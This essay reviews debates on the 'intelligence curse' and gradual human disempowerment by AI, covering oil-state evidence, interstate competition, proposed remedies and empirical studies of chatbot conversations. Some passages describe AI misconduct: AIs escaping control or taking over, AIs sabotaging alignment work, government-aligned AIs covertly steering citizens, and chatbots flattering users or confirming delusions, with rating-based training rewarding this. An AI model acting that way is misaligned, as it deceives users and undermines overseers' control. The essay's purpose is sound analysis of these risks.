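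The mortality figures that Drago and Laine quote from this comparison need correcting. Eibl and Hertog report that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, and that infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. These measures aren't comparable, because infant mortality counts deaths before the age of one and child mortality usually counts deaths before five. The labels also appear to be swapped. The World Bank's *Infant Mortality Rate for Oman* gives 157 for 1971, close to the 159 reported as child mortality. UNICEF's *Equatorial Guinea* gives an under-five rate of 109 for 2010, the same as the reported infant figure, while *Equatorial Guinea Infant Mortality Rate 2010s* gives an infant rate of about 75 for that year.

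Measured the same way in both countries, the rates of death before the age of five in 2010 were 109 in Equatorial Guinea and 12 in Oman, according to UNICEF's *Oman*. The gap is ninefold instead of twelvefold, so the contrast still holds. Starting the comparison in 1971 is less fair, because Equatorial Guinea produced little oil before the mid-1990s. Its under-five rate fell from 170 in 1995 to 109 in 2010 and 68 in 2024. That is real progress, but the rate is still more than six times as high as Oman's.

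### Why some oil rulers are generous

Sultan Said, Oman's first ruler with oil revenue, spent 75% of the 1968 budget on defense, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education. He thought schools bred rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". A left-wing revolt in the south grew into a campaign to take over the whole country, and in 1970 his son Qaboos deposed him with British backing. Qaboos thought development was the way to prevent a revolution. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and oil revenue also paid for a bigger army.

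Eibl and Hertog then tested whether the pattern holds worldwide. They compared each oil-rich country where a mass movement seriously threatened to overthrow the government with a weighted average of countries that faced no such threat, choosing the weights to match that country's record before the threat. Over the 15 years after the threat began, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison, and access to health care and education became more equal. They found no consistent gains where rebels only wanted to secede, or where the country had little oil. Left-wing movements accounted for the effect. These rulers increased repression as well as welfare.

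Drago and Laine doubt that this route would survive AI. They argue that rulers would still have an incentive to neglect people, so a regime that buys off its people under threat could go back to repression later. AI surveillance could also spot nearly every threat early, and autonomous drones could defeat an uprising without soldiers who might refuse to fire.

Oman is evidence against the idea that rulers will simply withdraw services once the pressure to provide them is gone. Its left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the state still provides generous services. Welfare systems are hard to remove, partly because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around. But that danger shrinks if the state can easily crush any opposition. So if Drago and Laine are right about surveillance and drones, Oman is weaker evidence about how an autocracy with advanced AI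 would behave than it seems.

### Norway and the dispute over the curse

Norway is the standard example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest bureaucracy and a critical press, long before it found oil. Few countries have such institutions, and Drago and Laine doubt that many could build them quickly.

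Norway's example is fairly encouraging for rich democracies, since they already have the institutions needed to manage a windfall. But Norway's government still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and much of that comes from people who work. Its success shows that a democracy can manage a windfall while it depends on its citizens, but no country has yet tested what happens when that dependence ends.

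Some scholars doubt that the resource curse exists. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no general tendency for growing resource income to make a country less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that foreign companies took much of the profit until governments nationalized their oil industries in the 1970s, and that oil has hindered democracy since then.

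If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm depends on who receives the income. Private companies own today's leading AI systems, so a government must tax them to get that income, which gives the companies leverage over the government. The greater danger for AI-rich countries might then be a state that serves a few companies rather than an all-powerful state, though neither would have much need of ordinary workers.

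The evidence on welfare has a similar problem. Most studies find worse health or education in resource-rich countries, but many of them control for GDP per person. Oil raises GDP, so these studies compare an oil state with countries that became equally rich by other means. It would be better to compare the oil state with the same country had it never found oil. Eibl and Hertog cite studies that come closer to this comparison and find that resources improve health and education. Drago and Laine also quote Eibl and Hertog's expectation that, without a threat, an oil regime will enrich a small elite and neglect everyone else. Eibl and Hertog assume this in their theory, and say their design could not test whether unthreatened oil regimes provide less welfare than states without oil.

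The history of oil states therefore supports a weaker claim than Drago and Laine's. Resource income lets rulers neglect their people, and some do, depending on their country's institutions and how much they fear revolt. The argument that AI is different depends on how AI would affect those two restraints, and we can learn little about that from oil.

### Could a generous state compete?

Competition with other states might prevent a government from looking after its citizens even if it wants to. In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes and colleagues argue that states can't freely choose how to organize themselves, because those with uncompetitive arrangements lose out to rivals. A new technology changes which arrangements can compete. For example, bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield and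 held power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry armies, and power and wealth became more evenly spread.

A technology that makes kinder societies possible can still leave people worse off if it also makes harsher societies possible and those are stronger. Industrial technology mostly made states stronger when their citizens were educated and free. Drago and Laine fear that labor-replacing AI will strengthen states that spend on machines instead of people. They don't expect abundance to end this pressure, and note that tensions between states have grown even though the world is richer than ever.

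The burden of supporting citizens depends on what the state promises them. If two rival states had equal, fully automated economies, each could grow by 20% a year by reinvesting everything. Suppose one instead gives its citizens a tenth of its output. If the payment rises in line with output, growth drops to 18%, and after 20 years the rival's economy is 40% larger. If the payment stays at its original amount, it becomes a trivial part of the budget, and the generous state's economy is only about 10% smaller than its rival's. Competition is therefore a much greater threat to people's share of the economy than to their basic income. A 10% disadvantage might still decide a close war, though alliances have long protected states far weaker than their neighbors.

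### Avert, diffuse, democratize

Drago and Laine want to change the incentives by changing which technologies people build. They would begin by averting catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and AIs that escape control. They propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, using AI to rewrite insecure old software, and doing more work on AI alignment, the degree to which an AI does what the people it serves want. Governments would fund these as crash programs, like the American effort to develop Covid vaccines.

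They also want to put AI in many people's hands. In the short term, companies would build tools that help people work rather than agents that replace them. Drago and Laine admit that this would only delay replacement, though in April 2025 they expected the delay to last at least a few years. In the long term, each person would have an AI aligned to them in detail, which would earn money by drawing on their judgment and local knowledge. The state would tax that income, so it would still have a reason to care about the person. This works only if the person's knowledge continues to add something that a company's own AI lacks, because otherwise anyone could copy the AI worker that the person owns.

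Finally, they want to democratize institutions through campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws and faster courts and legislatures. They would ban AIs from owning assets or sitting on company boards. They also suggest public funds that own stakes in automated companies and pay citizens directly, and perhaps a constitutional duty to meet basic needs. The last two measures resemble the UBI they distrust, but a constitutional right or a share in a fund is harder to withdraw than an annual payment.

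Drago and Laine tried to put the second part into practice by founding Workshop Labs, a public benefit corporation with Drago as chief executive and Laine as chief technology officer. It aimed to spread control of AI more widely by helping people pass their skills on to private AIs that they controlled. In April 2026 it joined Thinking Machines, the AI company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Drago and Laine now work there and say the mission continues, although Workshop Labs is now part of a larger developer.

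One objection to diffusion is that it gives more people the means to misuse AI. Drago recommends investing in open-source AI, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse* describes as a way to stop the owners of AI models from collecting excessive profits. But anyone can download an open-source model, including someone who wants to make a pathogen.

Drago and Laine answer that this is why averting catastrophes comes first. They would rely on many imperfect defenses, each catching some of what the others miss. The alternative is to lock AI down under a single authority, which would then control most of the economy and have little reason to give that power back. They expect a serious AI disaster to produce such a lockdown, so they think people who care about liberty should be the strongest supporters of safety technology. They add that if AI improves gradually, it would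 be harder for a rogue system to take over a world where many others have capable AI.

This is a good reason to build defenses, but it leaves open what a developer should do if they are late. Drago and Laine acknowledge that biological threats are the hardest for private companies to solve alone, and that new vaccines are approved slowly. Since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, the case for releasing it depends on which defenses already work.

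## Could people lose control even if every AI did as it was told?

Drago and Laine explain why a government might stop caring about its citizens, but citizens of a democracy could still vote it out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that votes would lose their force, and that people would also lose their power as customers and their influence over culture. This could happen even if each AI followed its instructions, and in the end even presidents and company owners might lose control.

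### What keeps societies serving people

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for societies as well as for AI systems. An economy, culture or state is aligned to the degree that it produces what people want. People align these systems explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or donate to a cause, and implicitly because the economy and the state need their work and cooperation. For example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work.

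Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. Governments have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but even the worst needed people to run them, and a system that fails to meet people's basic needs eventually collapses. If AI did the work, governments would no longer need people in this way, and that limit would disappear.

Competition drives the replacement of people by AI, as in Drago and Laine's account of companies. Regulation adds to the pressure, because companies must pay social contributions and follow safety and minimum-wage rules for human staff but face few such costs for AI systems. Once people expect AI to take over a skill, employers stop teaching it and students stop learning it, which speeds up the replacement.

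### Economy, culture and state

In the economy, AI would direct spending as well as do the work. Companies could let it choose their staff, suppliers and investments, and consumers could let it choose what they buy. Human overseers couldn't keep up with the speed and number of its decisions. Some incentives that already harm people would also get stronger. Today a harmful industry can have trouble hiring talented people because some refuse to work for it, but it could get as many capable AI workers as it wanted.

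Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture. Ideas and customs have always needed human hosts, so an ideology that destroys the people who hold it tends to die out with them. If AIs can create ideas and pass them on, a destructive ideology can outlive its followers. Ideas that AIs can easily reproduce would also have an advantage. In early 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like an emotionally volatile character called Sydney. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in Meta's Llama 3.1. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily copy it.

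One reader of the debate doubted that ideas friendly to humans would lose this contest. Even if supporters of these ideas paid for only 1% of the AIs producing content, that might be enough to make their content as engaging as anyone else's, and people would presumably prefer it. This is a good reply as long as people choose what they read and watch, but it is weaker if they leave that choice to an AI that somebody else designed.

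The state depends on its citizens to pay tax, provide security, and write, interpret and enforce the law. The arguments about tax and security resemble Drago and Laine's, including the point that soldiers, unlike drones, can refuse an order. Politicians might come to ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is, until citizens couldn't follow the law without an AI's help.

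The point about soldiers also applies to democracies, and it helps explain how the intelligence curse could take hold there. Governments accept election results partly because soldiers, police and officials may abandon a government that doesn't. A government with automated forces could ignore a result at less risk. That doesn't explain why most elected governments would want to, and a law could keep humans in those jobs.

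### Richer but powerless, or poor as well

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less influence over a growing economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food, housing or basic freedom.

Suppose people start with all of an economy's income, and their income then grows by 3% a year while the economy grows by 20%. After 30 years, their income is 2.4 times as high but makes up only 1% of the total. GDP figures and living standards would both look excellent. The authors compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped these cultures produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences, but they remain marginal within the states around them.

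Whether relative disempowerment becomes absolute depends on prices. If AI companies compete with people for land and energy, and food and housing become more than 2.4 times as expensive, the people in this example can afford less of them than before. Keeping everyone alive would still cost a small part of such a large economy, so any government or group of owners that wanted to could pay for it. Absolute disempowerment can therefore happen only if nobody with enough resources cares, or if no human controls enough resources.

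### Why one system might not rescue another

People usually rely on the state to correct the market, and on public opinion to correct the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence among the three can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both government policy and attitudes to smoking.

Solving the problem in one area can also move it to another. If AI takes people's wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This restores household income, but it gives the state leverage over citizens, who now depend on it for money while it no longer depends on them for revenue. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content gets more control over what they read. Giving voters more direct power avoids that, but makes the state more vulnerable to whatever is manipulating the voters.

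A critic asked why the three systems, which start out fairly healthy, wouldn't keep one another that way. The links between them can strengthen a good trend or a bad one, so the argument also has to explain why the trend would be bad. The authors' explanation is the incentive to replace people, which affects companies, media and governments at the same time.

### Four kinds of remedy

Kulveit and colleagues would begin by measuring how much influence people still have. They would also limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AIs' ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them, and countries that limit AI may end up weaker than those that don't.

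Another kind of remedy is to strengthen people's influence, through faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. The last kind is research into keeping a whole civilization of humans and AIs aligned with people, which the authors call "ecosystem alignment". They don't know what this would look like in practice, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

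### Would loyal advisers be enough?

Critics in the online discussion of the paper thought solving AI alignment would solve most of this problem. One argued that people would ask their AIs what each way of running a company or government would lead to, and reject any that would leave humans with no power. This wouldn't require much cooperation, because shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep their own power and would vote accordingly. The critic thought letting AIs make the decisions would be fine as long as humans still got to spend the profits.

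One of the paper's authors replied that companies and states, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AIs, so the AIs will serve those institutions, which are less aligned with people than they seem. Chief executives and prime ministers already spend much of their time serving the organizations they supposedly direct. The author also imagined a citizen whose AI warns that the government needs massive reform, but offers mental health advice instead of help because government-aligned systems are watching it.

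Another defender of the paper proposed a contest between two teams of humans and AIs. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, Team A wins, and its humans are no longer in control. The critic rightly asked why both teams couldn't survive. The contest produces this result only if keeping humans in charge greatly reduces a team's power and a small disadvantage is fatal. A fully loyal AI might win the contest and then hand what it gained back to its owners.

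A different reader listed assumptions under which power would more probably end up with a few humans than with AIs. One of the authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of these assumptions failing completely, but expected the one about AI rights to start failing first. If AIs could legally own property, the profits would no longer have to go to humans. The reader remained unconvinced and asked for a story, plausible at every step, that ends with AIs in control rather than dictators or rich shareholders. The story would have to explain, for example, why no politician could win an election by pointing out that people were starving while the country built monuments to AI.

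### How likely is it, and can it wait?

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners of capital. If AIs earn wages, competition from new copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the AI, and governments can tax whatever is left. Most people could still lose their power this way, but a small group would keep theirs. Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would compete until they lost everything, since truthful AIs could warn them and help them reach an agreement.

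Kulveit replied in the comments that both taxes and property rights depend on the state, so the state would have to carry more of the burden. Someone replying on his behalf explained that this is riskier than today's arrangement because a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Kulveit added that people may have little say over income collected in their name. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects revenue for "His Majesty", but the monarch, who once decided how to spend it, now has almost no control over it.

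A reader objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost the throne in a revolution. The history shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing their power, but it is poor evidence that they lose it without noticing.

Another co-author thought leaders might notice they were losing control and accept it anyway. They could take a deal that made them rich and powerful for a century, after which they would no longer control their AI. Each leader who took such a deal would put pressure on the others to follow. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the gains.

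Davidson also argues that work on gradual problems can wait, because people will understand the problems better once they appear and will have powerful AI to help. An AI takeover or a coup, by contrast, may leave no time to respond. He doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long if millions of AIs were working on alignment. They would either be loyal enough to fix the remaining faults or sabotage the work, which is the more familiar danger.

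Waiting is sensible only if people can still act when the problem becomes obvious. Relative disempowerment would make that hard, because growth and good living standards hide the loss. Davidson describes a similar possibility when trying to make the best case for the paper. With about 20 leading AI companies competing for customers, most people might choose AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks, even though truthful AI is available, and then adopt beliefs that justify the choice.

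Estimates of how likely this is vary widely. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if alignment succeeds, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. None of these judgments comes from a model that others could check.

### Would handing over control be a loss?

Davidson thinks handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is well aligned. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so a better decision-maker could give people more of what they want. Insisting that humans make the decisions might one day be like leaving them to a ten-year-old.

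Kulveit responded by asking whom the AI would be aligned with. If the US government's AIs serve the state as a whole, officials will end up approving decisions they have no real power to change. If the AIs serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship. Both sides suggest giving each citizen an AI representative, which would avoid this choice. But someone would have to make sure that the representatives were honest and that institutions had to listen to them.

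A more radical objection is that losing power to AIs might not be bad even if their goals differ from ours. One reader argued that the decline of the aristocracy was good for most people and didn't necessarily make individual aristocrats worse off. On this view, AIs may have interests that matter morally, and the law could protect humans as it now protects individuals who are much weaker than society as a whole. Humans without jobs could live off their property, as retired people do. Others asked what would make superintelligent AIs obey such laws, given that chimpanzees could never have made humans obey theirs. Like Millidge, they expected AIs to end up owning the capital.

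The moral argument depends on whether AIs can be conscious. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of a "Disneyland with no children", a thriving civilization with nobody conscious left to enjoy it. If AIs are conscious, a future they largely control could still contain much of value, but that wouldn't justify taking control from people who hadn't agreed to give it up.

### A public that fights back

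In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues from a sociological standpoint that the theory describes feedback that makes the danger worse but leaves out feedback that could slow it down. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12 and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023, yet the public in the theory seems to watch passively. AI also seems to spread at much the same pace everywhere in the theory, although the European Union, China and the United States are regulating it in very different ways.

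Jedlička calls the possible turning point a "social singularity", when people's reaction to an expected decisive breakthrough in AI becomes strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it. A prediction of disempowerment could then help prevent it. Alternatively, society might split between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost their livelihoods to it. He admits that uprisings can fail and strengthen the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before any revolt.

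He is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about resistance. But a strike works because employers need the strikers, and revolutions often succeed because soldiers change sides. AI threatens both kinds of leverage, so resistance is much more likely to work early. Different national rules would help less if the countries with the fewest limits also became the most powerful, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

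### Measuring disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labor's and capital's, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much popular content comes mainly from AI. For politics, they would look at AI's role in courts, policymaking and security, and at how complex laws have become. These measures would show where AI was replacing people, but not whether its decisions served people well, which is what the two sides disagree about.

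Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in the lives of individual chatbot users. Two of the four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two worked at Anthropic. The team used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values.

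Sharma and colleagues' definition concerns how someone handles a given situation. A prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values counts as empowered, while a president misled by a chatbot does not. So people could score well in a society where they had no jobs and no real vote. Finding out whether governments neglect citizens they no longer need would require comparing governments over time. The study is more directly relevant to culture, because it shows how often people let an AI shape their beliefs and choices. Sharma and colleagues also link it to the wider economy by suggesting that teams of humans and AIs may outcompete humans working alone, even if what the teams produce no longer reflects their human members' values.

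About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because the chatbot confirmed a delusion of persecution. Severe potential to replace moral judgment or distort actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

| Signs of actual harm | Share of conversations |
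|---|---|
| User adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| User took an action that didn't reflect their values | 0.018% |
| User adopted a moral judgment that wasn't their own | none found |

These figures probably understate the harm, since many people never return to tell a chatbot they regret following its advice. The researchers saw only single conversations with one company's product, and their classifier made mistakes. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users rated, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be new models, a change in who gave ratings, or users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems.

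Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. Ratings were much lower when users had acted on the advice and regretted it, but higher than average when they had come to believe something false. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings alone could therefore reward disempowering behavior. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind developers use to score a chatbot's answers during training. On 360 invented conversations, choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change how often the answers were disempowering.
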